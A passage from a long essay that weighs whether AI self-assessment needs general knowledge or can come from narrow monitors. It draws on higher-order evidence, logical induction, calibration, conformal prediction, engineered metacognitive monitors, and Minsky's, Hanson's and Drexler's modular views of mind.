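Dawid's forecaster calculates perfectly from probabilities that may fit the world poorly. The parent may also calculate badly. At four in the morning, she might work out a dose of medicine at 15 milligrams per kilogram for a child of 12.4 kilograms and get 186 milligrams. She ought to wonder whether she has multiplied correctly, but coherence doesn't allow it. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Since 12.4 × 15 = 186 is a truth of arithmetic, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about the 87,653rd digit of π, which a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone with coherent probabilities can allow for a faulty instrument, but not for mistakes in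 her own calculation.

Philosophers study this gap as higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* notes that an uncontroversial definition is hard to find and uses cases instead. In the best-known case, which appears in Elga's *Lucky to Be Rational*, a pilot does some tricky calculations and becomes confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement. Elga thinks she should become much less confident that her calculations are correct.

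The altitude warning suggests that the pilot reasoned badly, not that the tank is emptier than she thought. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts such evidence with an updated weather forecast, which gives someone a reason to change her mind about tomorrow's weather without suggesting that she had reasoned badly before.

If pilots at that altitude get such calculations right 60% of the time, it seems she should be about 60% confident in her answer. To reach that number, she has to treat her answer like a reading on a display and ignore how she got it. But she still has the figures for fuel, distance and rate of consumption, and if they imply that she will reach Hawaii, a perfect reasoner would conclude that she will, whatever the altitude. Christensen accepts that the most rational response to evidence that one is malfunctioning may violate some epistemic ideal.

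The pilot also knows that 60% isn't the confidence her figures support, because a correct calculation would leave her nearly certain one way or the other. Philosophers call a mismatch between what someone believes and what she thinks her evidence supports "epistemic akrasia", and many consider it irrational. Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, compares two ways of accommodating higher-order evidence and finds that the more promising one makes akrasia more common than people suppose. He suggests that this might not be bad.

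Some philosophers doubt that the pilot's original belief becomes irrational. In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio (2014) describes a conflict between two good rules. Under one, the pilot should believe what her figures support; under the other, she should suspend judgement when she may be impaired. Lasonen-Aarnio finds problems with every way of reconciling them, including merging them into one rule that covers all cases. She concludes that a belief can be rational even when the believer has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't. Michael Titelbaum argues that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality, however good the misleading evidence for them. On his view, a pilot who has reasoned correctly can't rationally conclude that her figures fail to support her answer. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*,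 Bradley (2025) grants that it is highly plausible that one should lower one's confidence, but notes that attempts to say precisely how have run into problems. He proposes that the meaning of "ought" varies with context, so different answers about what one ought to believe are true in different contexts.

An engineer can leave much of this dispute unresolved, because she has to choose a policy before anyone takes off. Ignoring altitude warnings works well for pilots who calculated correctly and kills some of those who didn't, and the pilots themselves can't tell which group they are in. Even if Titelbaum is right about what the successful pilot's figures support, a safe system would discount its answer at high altitude. It has to base that discount on facts about the reasoner, which the fuel figures don't contain. This seems to me the best reason to accept premise 2.

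A critic of premise 2 can reply that "my calculation came out as enough" and "I am at high altitude" are two more facts about the world, which the model can include as it would facts about a thermometer. That is true, and a sensible pilot probably does this. But the model then has to treat the result of arithmetic as uncertain, so its user is no longer the perfectly coherent reasoner who didn't need the second assessment.

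### Too much to calculate

Perfect coherence is out of reach in any case. Without simplifying assumptions, a reasoner needs a probability for every combination of answers to describe how a set of yes-or-no claims depend on each other. Ten claims have 1,024 combinations, and three hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Assuming that most claims are independent of most others greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed, but exact calculation can still be infeasible when the remaining connections are dense. Kadane similarly objected that Dawid's forecaster would have to anticipate every observation and every new meteorological theory that might affect his forecasts, and never forget anything relevant. Kadane considered even listing the possibilities "beyond human capability".

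Any real reasoner therefore takes shortcuts, leaving out most of what it knows and approximating the rest. The resulting probability doesn't include the chance that the shortcut was bad. If the parent ignores product recalls because nearly all of them are irrelevant, she gets 0.83, which doesn't reflect the risk of ignoring them. Estimating that risk separately, from how often her quick judgements have turned out wrong, would be monitoring.

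### A market in mathematical claims

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a theory of probability for a reasoner that hasn't had time to work everything out. In their set-up, a slow program proves new theorems day by day, and the reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements in the meantime. They treat each probability as a market price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 30% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents.

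The customers, called traders, are computer programs that run reasonably fast (in polynomial time) and can see the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

Suppose shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" keep selling for 30 cents as n grows. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells these shares makes about 20 cents on each, on average, and keeps profiting until the price drops to about 10 cents. The trader doesn't need to be able to calculate any of the digits. Another trader might look for a statement and its negation whose prices add up to less than a dollar, and buy both without understanding either.

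Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run such a market. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one giant trader, giving each a budget and assigning smaller stakes to those further down the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the giant trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The giant trader can never win more than a dollar in total, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1.

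Mathematical statements can describe computations, including the market's own, so "the price of this share will be above 70 cents on day n" is also a statement with a price. Traders correct such prices like any others, and over time the market's probabilities about its own current probabilities become accurate. The market can even handle paradoxical statements, such as one that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the share would be worth a dollar and traders would buy it. If it were clearly above, they would sell. As n grows, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side it will fall on.

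A logical inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. Part of this is that its probability for a statement today comes to match the probability it expects to have later. That is not yet trust, as a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), illustrates. A reasoner at 50% might expect to discover the truth tomorrow and react insanely, becoming certain of whichever answer is false. Its expected probability for tomorrow would still be 50%. A further theorem rules this out. Very roughly,

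E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

If the reasoner assumes that it will later give the statement φ a probability above p, then under that assumption it already gives φ a probability of at least p, with an error that shrinks to zero as the days pass. The exact theorem blurs the threshold p slightly, because a reasoner that knew its later probabilities precisely could predict the paradoxical statements better than its later self.

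This is the best formal support for critics of premise 2, because it drops the assumption of perfect calculation and still needs no separate monitor. The support is only partial, because premise 2 requires a system to assess its own beliefs but doesn't require a separate component to do so. A logical inductor does assess its own beliefs, using the same process it uses for everything else. The traders aren't narrow components in the sense of premise 4 either, because any of them can look up any price, even though each may do one small job.

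The theorem also assumes that the algorithm always runs exactly as written. Under that assumption, a logical inductor has good reason to trust its later beliefs, since they will result from more computation. A pilot who is still climbing has reason to trust her later beliefs less, because the thinner air can impair her thinking.

The algorithm is too slow to use in practice, and Garrabrant and colleagues, who call its running time "abysmal", did not intend it for practical use. Its guarantees concern the long run, and no computer program can calculate in general how long the probabilities of theorems will take to become accurate. Such a program would make it possible to determine by computer whether any given statement is provable, which logicians have shown is impossible. A logical inductor also has monitoring but no control, because it doesn't decide what to think about next. It can estimate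 that a calculation is probably wrong but can't choose to check it.

### Who judges the judge?

Assessing her judgement about the fever needn't commit the parent to an endless series of further assessments. In the thermometer example, suppose she isn't sure about the 40% and thinks the true rate of faults in the batch is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. For a single reading only the average matters, and that is still 40%, so the probability of fever is still 0.46. Any doubts about how likely each rate is would go into the average in the same way.

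Another level of assessment is useful only when it could change the answer. The extra uncertainty can do that once she has new evidence to learn from. If a friend's thermometer from the same batch proves faulty, the higher rate becomes more likely, and the chance that her own is faulty rises from 40% to 50%. If she had been sure of the 40% rate, her friend's faulty thermometer would not have changed her estimate.

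Adding a separate monitor doesn't end the regress, because that monitor either goes unchecked or needs a monitor of its own. If a system assesses itself with its ordinary reasoning, anything it learns about reasoning can improve its assessments too, but a flaw in that reasoning may cause errors in both the answer and the check. For example, a pilot who is short of oxygen can redo her calculation and repeat the mistake.

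Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, advises people to think mostly about the object level, less about how reliable they and others are, and less still about how well they judge reliability, using the same skills at every level. In an example from his own work, a colleague advised him to improvise a lesson and see what happened, but he trusted his own judgement over hers and spent about two months writing a careful script. The lesson failed. He concluded that he was no better than she was at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. He had used an object-level fact, the lesson's failure, to correct his opinion two levels up about how well he judged reliability.

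To follow this advice, a thinker needs a cue to turn from the problem to her own reliability. Elga's pilot does so because she notices her altitude. She could not have relied on how the calculation felt, since, as Elga notes, pilots with hypoxia have crashed planes while happily and confidently making terrible decisions. An oxygen alarm, which is about as narrow as a component can be, would have warned her.

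## The view that a small separate monitor is enough

Suppose pilots get 99% of their calculations right when an oxygen alarm is silent and 60% when it is sounding. The alarm contains no information about fuel, distance or arithmetic, but a pilot who knows this record can use it to estimate how far to trust her answer without considering what the answer is about. Those who deny premise 3 think that monitoring in general can work this way. A monitor would learn which beliefs to trust from a record of past successes and failures and a few signals that tend to go with them.

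Experiments are needed to determine how good such signals are, whether they are feelings of confidence in people or patterns of internal activity in language models. Mathematics can establish the best that a monitor of this kind could achieve, and the results partly support both sides.

### A forecaster who knows no meteorology

Oakes showed that no deterministic forecasting rule stays calibrated whatever happens, because events could depend on the forecasts. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can stay calibrated by choosing partly at random. Each day the forecaster draws a forecast using odds based on the record so far, and the day's weather is assumed not to depend on the draw. The forecaster can then bring the stated probabilities as close as they like to the actual frequencies, on any sequence of wet and dry days, without a barometer or a theory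 of weather. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, reports that many journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result "cannot be true", and that seven years passed between the technical report and publication.

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives one of the simplest methods. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10%. For each one, he keeps a running count of the wet days that followed that forecast, minus the number expected from it. This difference is called the gap. If he has said 30% on twenty days and eight were wet instead of the expected six, the gap for 30% is +2. If he has also said 40% on twenty days and seven were wet instead of eight, the gap for 40% is −1.

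Today he chooses between these two forecasts at random, with odds that make the gaps cancel on average. He says 30% with probability ⅓ and 40% with probability ⅔, since ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0. If he says 30% and it rains, the gap of 2 widens to 2.7. If he says 40% and it rains, the gap of −1 narrows to −0.4. A dry day has the opposite effects. Foster and Hart judge the whole record by the sum of the squared gaps, and the main part of any change in that sum is twice the old gap times the new error. The average of gap times error is

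wet: ⅓ × 2 × 0.7 + ⅔ × (−1) × 0.6 ≈ 0.07

dry: ⅓ × 2 × (−0.3) + ⅔ × (−1) × (−0.4) ≈ 0.07

The expected damage is the same whatever the weather, so choosing the weather to thwart the forecaster would achieve nothing. The damage is also small, because the two forecasts are neighbours, and a finer scale makes it smaller. The rest of the change is at most 1 a day, which is too little to matter in the long run. He can always find a suitable pair, because the gap is never negative for 0% and never positive for 100%. If the gap for some forecast is exactly zero, he gives that forecast. Otherwise, the gap must change sign between two neighbouring forecasts.

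This forecaster uses his past errors to choose his next forecast, which Dawid's coherent forecaster could not do. But Foster and Hart point out that he isn't predicting anything. They call the method "backcasting" because each forecast serves only to offset past errors.

The guarantee is also slow. Hart's proof, which uses a theorem of John von Neumann's about two-player games, limits the average error to 1/N after N³ days. That means an error of at most ten percentage points after 1,000 days, and one point after a million days, or about 2,700 years. Real weather isn't chosen by an opponent, so the error would usually be smaller. This worst-case rate, in which the total error over T days grows like T^(2/3), was the best known for more than two decades. Recently other researchers lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount, and Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for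 Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, give an explicit exponent of about 0.663.

Calibration is useful when building a large system from parts because it allows one part to use another's output without any information about how the other part works. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were badly calibrated, so the team that placed the orders had learned to buy more than the forecasts suggested. When a more accurate, calibrated model replaced the old one, the retailer lost money until the team stopped adding to its orders.

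### Two calibrated forecasters

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster says 30% every day. Another says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% and 10% of those days respectively. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second is more useful to someone planning a picnic.

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, separates them. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better. The first forecaster scores

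0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

and the same calculation gives the second 0.09. To see where the difference comes from, sort the days into bins by forecast. Let w_k be the share of days in bin k, f_k the forecast for that bin, o_k the frequency of rain in it, and o the frequency of rain overall. Then

Brier score = Σ w_k (f_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k (o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is the resolution, which measures how far the frequencies in the bins differ from the overall frequency. The last term is the base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the climate and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 here. Both forecasters have a calibration error of zero. The first puts every day in one bin, so his resolution is also zero and his score stays at 0.21. The second has a resolution of 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12, so her score is 0.09. Her resolution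 comes from knowing something about the weather on particular days. The forecaster who repairs his record by drawing lots has no such knowledge. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

The difference matters to anyone who acts on the forecasts. Suppose a farmer pays $2 to cover her hay and loses $10 if she leaves it out in the rain, so she should cover it whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. With the first forecaster, she covers it every day and pays $2 a day. With the second, she covers it on a quarter of the days, sometimes leaves it out in the rain on the others, and loses an average of $1.25 a day. Foster and Hart (2026) prove in *Proper Calibeating* that the calibration error, measured in the farmer's own costs, equals her regret, which is the amount she could have saved by responding differently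 to the same forecasts. Her regret is zero with either forecaster. Calibration keeps her from misusing the forecasts she gets, but she still pays $0.75 a day more with the first forecaster because those forecasts are less informative.

A monitor can remove someone else's calibration error without knowing the subject. *Calibeating* shows that it can do this simply by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the whole calibration error, whatever the weather, and preserves the forecaster's expertise. For the quiz player who reported 99% when he was right and 90% when he was wrong, the monitor would soon turn every 99% into 100% and every 90% into something close to zero. It could not help his neighbour, who said 60% every time, because it has no way to tell her right answers from her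 wrong ones.

The monitor needs a signal to sort them, and even a simple signal can improve its forecasts a lot. In the earlier example of weather that came in spells, it rained on 80% of days after a wet day and 20% of days after a dry one. A forecaster who always said 50% scored 0.25. A monitor that used only the previous day's weather would improve that to 0.16.

The case against premise 3 is strongest here. Under that premise, monitoring *may* need any piece of knowledge, but critics can reply that a handful of signals might supply nearly all the achievable resolution. For the parent, the hour of the night and the missing glasses could be two of those signals, though the recall notice could not. How much resolution requires other information depends on the subject, and the formula doesn't determine it.

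### Error margins for any predictor

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, puts reliable error margins on a predictor's outputs without examining how the predictor works. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes several versions, of which the most practical is split conformal prediction. A clinic with a program that predicts how long patients take to recover would use it as follows.

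1. Train the program on one set of past patients and keep 99 others aside.
2. Run the program on each of the 99 and note how many days it was wrong by.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 4 days.
4. For each new patient, report the prediction plus or minus 4 days. If the program predicts 11 days, report 7 to 15.

Before the clinic sees the new patient, her interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the true figure. In general, with n patients set aside and a tolerated miss rate of α, the clinic takes the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

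The proof ranks the new patient's error with the other 99. If nothing distinguishes her from the earlier patients, her error is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the smallest 90. This holds however bad the program is, though a useless program makes large errors in step 2 and so produces wide intervals.

"Nothing marks her out" assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the patients, old and new, is equally probable. This assumption is weaker than it sounds, since it doesn't restrict how recovery times are distributed or what causes them. But it does require that conditions stay the same. If a new strain of the illness arrives, the 99 old errors are no longer a fair sample, and the clinic will keep promising 90% until someone notices.

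Statisticians can adjust for some kinds of change. If the clinic knows how its mix of patients has shifted, it can give more weight to old patients who resemble the new ones. Other versions of the method widen the interval a little after each miss and narrow it a little after each success, which keeps the long-run miss rate near its target even without exchangeability. Like the forecaster with his gaps, these versions respond to a change only after it has caused errors.

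The simple procedure also gives everyone the same margin of 4 days, so it doesn't show which predictions are shaky. The clinic can fix this by dividing each error in step 2 by an estimate of how hard that patient is to predict, which gives difficult patients wider intervals. The guarantee holds however the errors are scored, but Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method, since a poor one leads to intervals too wide to use. The clinic therefore needs some medical knowledge to make the intervals informative, though not to get the 90% guarantee.

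### From the average patient to this one

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower her blood pressure, and the range is right 95% of the time. The 95% is an average over everyone who comes to the clinic, so the doctor could be wrong about every patient under 25 and make up for it by being right more often about older ones. A young patient would want the 95% to apply to people like her, and ideally to her exact age, history and symptoms.

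Without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee that. Vovk proved this in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman published a proof in 2014. Suppose patients' details vary continuously, as weight and temperature do, so that no two patients are exactly alike. Then any method that guarantees 95% for every patient, whatever the facts of medicine turn out to be, must give intervals of infinite average length.

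This is because the clinic has never seen anyone with exactly this patient's details. Patients very close to her may all have improved by 10 points, but the data don't rule out that people with exactly her details get worse by 50. Most doctors would dismiss such a spike as absurd, but a method without assumptions can't rule it out, so it has to allow for every outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that such a method can do no better than a procedure that ignores the data and gives an interval containing every number 95% of the time and an empty interval the other 5%. This is true even when the real relationship is smooth, because the method still has to allow for spikes.

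Barber and colleagues tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage on average within every group that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. One crude way to meet it is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of patients, fell within one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. This makes the intervals very wide, and they proved that no method can do essentially better.

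These theorems give some support to premise 3. They show that a track record of average reliability can't be applied to an individual patient without assumptions about which patients are alike, and those assumptions naturally come from knowledge of medicine. But the theorems apply to every method, including one used by a general reasoner with access to everything. An engineer could also build a few good assumptions into a narrow monitor, since the theorems don't show that the assumptions must come from everything someone knows.

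The usual compromise is to fix the groups in advance. If the clinic sorts its patients by age band and repeats the procedure within each band, the 95% guarantee holds within each one. Each group needs about 20 past patients before its intervals can rule anything out. That is easy with five age bands, but twenty yes-or-no questions about each patient give about a million combinations, and the clinic would need records of some twenty million people even if they were spread evenly.

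Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues introduced in 2018, makes better use of the data. It applies to probabilities instead of intervals, and it requires calibration within every group on a list. The groups may overlap, so one patient might count as a woman, a smoker and someone under 25. The method starts with any predictor and searches for a group whose outcomes don't match their forecast, such as smokers with a forecast of 20% who fall ill 35% of the time. It moves those forecasts towards the actual frequency and searches again. Each correction lowers the average squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end.

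The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a thousand times as many groups of similar size might require just a few times as many patients. The work of checking grows in proportion to the number of groups, unless the list has some structure that makes bad groups easy to find. Small groups remain difficult because it takes a long time to collect data on enough rare patients. As the list grows, the corrections also contain more medical knowledge. A predictor calibrated on every group a doctor could think of has absorbed much of what doctors know, so it is no longer obvious that a small monitor produced the calibration.

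A monitor that learns only from its record also can't use general knowledge to change an estimate of reliability before the first failure, as the recalled thermometer shows. Even if a designer added the faulty batch to the list of groups as soon as the factory announced it, the monitor would have no record for that group until families reported false fevers, whereas the parent needed only the factory's notice.

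### Monitors that engineers have built

Engineers have been adding monitors to AI systems for decades, usually without such theorems. The philosopher Michael Anderson and the computer scientist Donald Perlis designed one of the best known, the metacognitive loop, to make programs less brittle. It is modeled on how people deal with failed expectations and has three steps: note the anomaly, assess what kind of problem it is, and guide a response into place. The program might ignore the anomaly, try again, ask for help or relearn the task.

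In one set of experiments, a program learned by trial and error to collect rewards in a small grid, and the researchers then changed the rewards. An ordinary learner was slow to unlearn the old places and kept going back to them. The version with the loop stored expectations about the size and frequency of its rewards. When the actual rewards differed enough from these, it explored more or discarded what it had learned and started again, and it recovered better than the ordinary learner.

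The expectations concerned only the size and timing of rewards, so the same loop could monitor very different tasks. That is a success for the critics of premise 3. But the loop can respond only to a failed expectation. A thermometer that reads a degree too high produces readings that look like ordinary fevers, so nothing triggers the first step. The second step is harder to keep narrow. Rewards might be low because the world has changed, a sensor is broken or the program has had bad luck, and it can take a good deal of knowledge to tell which. Anderson and Perlis are betting that a short list of general problems and remedies will usually be enough.

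SOFAI ("slow and fast AI"), developed by researchers at IBM and several universities, combines fast solvers, which answer from past experience, with slow solvers, which reason a problem through. A fast solver proposes an answer together with its confidence. The metacognitive part then quickly checks that confidence, the solver's record on similar problems, and the time left. If the answer doesn't pass, the metacognitive part estimates whether a slow solver is likely to improve on it by enough to justify the extra time. It therefore controls which solver is used as well as monitoring the answers. In tests on finding routes across a grid with penalties for certain squares and moves, the combination did better overall than either kind of solver alone. It relied on the slow solver at first and shifted to the fast one as it gained experience.

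The metacognitive part can run these checks without understanding the problem. But the checks depend on the record containing similar problems, and someone has to define "similar". If a new kind of problem looks like an old one, the monitor will accept a confident wrong answer from the fast solver. A 2025 version, SOFAI-LM, uses an ordinary language model as the fast solver and a reasoning model as the slow one. Its developers tested it on colouring graphs and debugging code, where a checker can mechanically find two neighbouring points of the same colour or run the program. The monitor can stay simple on such tasks because a wrong answer is easy to recognise, but few mechanical checks exist for a diagnosis or a business plan.

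Error detectors in recent AI systems fall into four kinds, according to Shakarian's survey. One is a second model trained to predict the first model's mistakes. For example, one network fills in a sudoku, another marks the squares that look wrong, and a conventional solver redoes those. Such a detector is likely to catch errors like those it was trained on but may miss others. Another kind compares the answer with those of alternative models and treats certain disagreements as a warning. Since the models usually learn from the same data, they can agree on a wrong answer. A third kind, the consistency check, looks for combinations of outputs that break a rule, so it misses any error that doesn't break one.

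The last kind, the critique model, checks a language model's reasoning and produces a written explanation of what seems to be wrong with it. It can find mistakes that the other three would miss because it is usually a large language model itself, with very broad knowledge. For the same reason, it is a module only in the loose sense, not a narrow component.

Detecting errors well doesn't ensure better answers. Shakarian cites a theorem about tasks with several labels, under which even a very accurate detector may not help if the system can respond only by changing the label. Knowing that the animal in a photograph isn't a wolf doesn't tell the system which animal it is. A poor detector can also be useful. In one system that turns mathematics problems into equations, fewer than half of the alarms were correct (a precision of 0.488), yet the whole system reached an accuracy of 0.877. Each alarm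 sent the problem to a more powerful language model, so a false alarm led only to some extra computation.

That design may be the most promising form of the view. The small monitor only has to judge whether an answer needs a closer look, not how reliable it is. Many false alarms are acceptable if a closer look takes little time and computation, but the monitor must rarely miss an unreliable answer, since nothing else will catch it. The closer look, however, comes from a system with far more knowledge than the monitor has. Someone who accepts premise 3 can therefore endorse this design, because the narrow part decides only when to assess an answer, and a broader part makes the assessment.

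In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2008), the philosopher Aaron Sloman describes a similar division of labour. He argues for a separate module that monitors the others and switches between them, because otherwise every module would need its own tests for when to hand over control. He adds fast alarms that recognise patterns and can interrupt everything else. These alarms sometimes go off when they should not and sometimes fail to go off when they should, so a further layer has to learn when to let them interrupt. Sloman allows that decisions at this higher level may be as complex as any others.

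He also describes a way to watch the monitors without adding endless layers of them. In her doctoral work, Catriona Kennedy built a system for detecting intruders in software in which several monitors watch the main program and one another. After training, each can spot unusual behaviour in any of the others and restore the damaged one's original code, so an intruder has to disable all of them at once. This works against an attacker because the original code is known to be good. It would not help with a fault that was there from the start, since every monitor would have been trained to treat it as normal.

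## The view that generality can come from combining specialised parts

Kennedy's monitors protect one another, though none of them could protect itself. People who accept all four premises but reject the conclusion think judgement could work similarly. A system of narrow components might be able to assess a belief against everything known, even if no single component can.

Combining specialised parts can, in principle, produce generality. A logic gate, the smallest working part of a computer chip, takes in one or two bits and puts out one. No single gate can add two numbers, but about forty wired together can add any two whole numbers up to 255, and every large language model runs on chips built from such gates. If gates count as narrow components, a system built only of narrow components can do anything a computer can do.

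Defenders of the argument therefore have to say which parts they mean. Builders who want to use narrow parts are thinking of components such as a fever detector, a stock-market predictor or a translation program, rather than individual logic gates. Each component does a recognisable job and passes on its results. The claim worth debating is that no number of such components will produce good self-assessment unless something general connects them.

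### Minsky's society of agents

The best-known defence of building minds from small parts is *The Society of Mind* (1986) by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Minsky called the parts agents, and the book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agent as any part of the mind simple enough to understand by itself, even if groups of agents are much harder to understand. In the opening chapter, *Prologue*, he asks how such groups can do what separate agents can't. Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* quotes him as saying that in the brain "there's no place that knows everything", because each part gets only some ideas from the parts it is connected to. This is close to premise 4 applied to the whole brain, and Minsky meant it as a description of how people think.

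He and Seymour Papert had come to this view partly by building a robot that stacked blocks. No single method of seeing worked well. The robot could rarely make out an object's shape from vision alone, so it also had to use knowledge of which objects were likely to be there. This supports having many kinds of process but counts against keeping them narrow, since knowledge about likely objects had to reach the part that handled vision.

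In a section called *B-Brains*, Minsky proposes a form of self-monitoring that divides a brain into an A-brain, which senses and acts on the outside world, and a B-brain, which senses and acts on the A-brain. If A seems to repeat itself, B makes it do something else. B makes A take a higher-level view when it is lost in detail, and focus on details when it is too vague. B also inhibits activity that seems confused and makes A remember actions that B considers good.

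B could spot repetition without understanding the subject. A narrow component might detect that a parent is stuck in a loop between ringing a doctor and waiting until morning, or that a mathematician keeps trying the same failed proof. It would have no reason to interrupt a parent who reads a thermometer once and draws the obvious conclusion, even if the manufacturer had recalled that thermometer. Deciding that A has done something good is harder still, because B needs a standard to judge it by. Minsky allows B to learn, and to experiment on A as A experiments on the world, but B can discover only what shows up in A's activity.

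### Hanson's modules and Drexler's services

The economist Robin Hanson also thinks of a mind as a large set of modules, none of them fully general. On this view, people are capable because they have accumulated many good methods, and AI will improve by accumulating them too. One commenter in the forum thread *Steelmaning AI risk critiques* says this matches the experience of thinking, which feels like many rules of thumb and automatic behaviours that happen to work, with no general module in charge, although that feeling is poor evidence of how thinking works.

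In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes the engineering case, starting from human organisations. A chemical company employs organic chemists, accountants, mechanical engineers and people who deal with customers. They could train at the same time because each field depends little on the others, and the company would gain little by merging their daily work into one job. Their coordinator needs only a limited part of what each knows.

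Drexler imagines the tasks an AI might face as a space in which similar tasks are close together and each AI service covers a region. A program could represent every task and every service as a vector and send each task to the services with the nearest vectors. Drexler cites a search method that finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds. A task that no existing service covers goes to a service that develops new ones, which is slow the first time but fills the gap. Drexler argues that a well-integrated collection of services that can keep extending itself in this way already is a general AI.

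Suppose the thermometer recall enters such a system. Because it concerns a faulty product, the nearest services might be those that handle refunds. A well-trained matcher would probably also connect thermometers with fevers, because many texts mention both. It would have more trouble with the brother's confession that he held the thermometer against his mug of tea, because the confession doesn't resemble a medical question. Nearness in Drexler's space measures similarity, but one fact can be relevant to another without being similar to it. This is the routing objection that Fodor raised against massive modularity.

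Drexler could answer that individual services may contain a great deal of knowledge. He points out that a translation service might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry while only translating. A monitoring service could likewise do a single job with access to everything, but it would be a module only in the loose sense, and someone could accept the whole argument and still build it.

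Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubts that complex tasks divide as neatly as Drexler supposes. To write about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of them, which drew on much else he knew and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. He also expects that combining modules to do well at new tasks "will require a broad understanding of the world". He doesn't object to a general AI having modules, only to modules whose roles and connections people have to specify or understand, because systems that learn their own internal structure have tended to do better.

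Hanson (2019) replies in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that critics like Ngo exaggerate the advantages of unified systems, much as Marx and Engels exaggerated those of giant firms when they predicted that a monopolist would dominate each industry. He argues that a firm does better to make in-house whatever it must coordinate tightly with its core decisions, but that smaller firms are otherwise more efficient. He expects AI systems of much larger scope to need more internal structure than today's systems.

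Self-monitoring is a borderline case by this test. Companies hire outside auditors to check their accounts, so checking can be a separate service. But auditors need wide access to information to do this narrow job. An auditor who saw only what the finance department chose to send would be of little use, and in many countries the law entitles auditors to see all the books.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, criticises it for neglecting foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The report had given the impression that engineers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. Today a translation service and a contract-drafting service may be the same model with different instructions, so a system made of such services can have specialised assignments without having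 narrow parts.

### Where specialised parts come from

Some people accept that minds contain many specialised parts but think one general learning method builds them. A commenter in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques* makes this objection to Hanson, and animal experiments give it some support. In 2000, researchers reported rerouting visual signals in young ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The region developed features typical of visual areas, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual. Its specialisation therefore came largely from the signals it received.

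The forum essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* distinguishes between compact intelligence and an ensemble. General intelligence is compact if a single method, not composed of narrower ones, can deal efficiently with real-world problems. It is an ensemble if it consists of many narrow problem-solvers and some procedure for selecting, creating and combining them. If intelligence is compact, getting better at prediction in one subject would improve prediction in others, whereas an ensemble would mostly have to learn each subject separately.

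The essay leans towards the ensemble, mainly because of evidence about people. Some people with brain damage can no longer tell faces apart but still recognise objects, and a few have the opposite problem. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The essay argues that a fully general method for recognising faces would not narrow like this. It also mentions counterevidence from people born blind, whose visual brain areas take on other work, such as reading braille.

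A commenter replies that a mind might use one process for everything, create special processes as it needs them, or be limited to roughly the set it already has. The essay's author answers that the ensemble was meant to be a mind that creates its own processes. Few people in this debate, then, defend a fixed collection of narrow parts.

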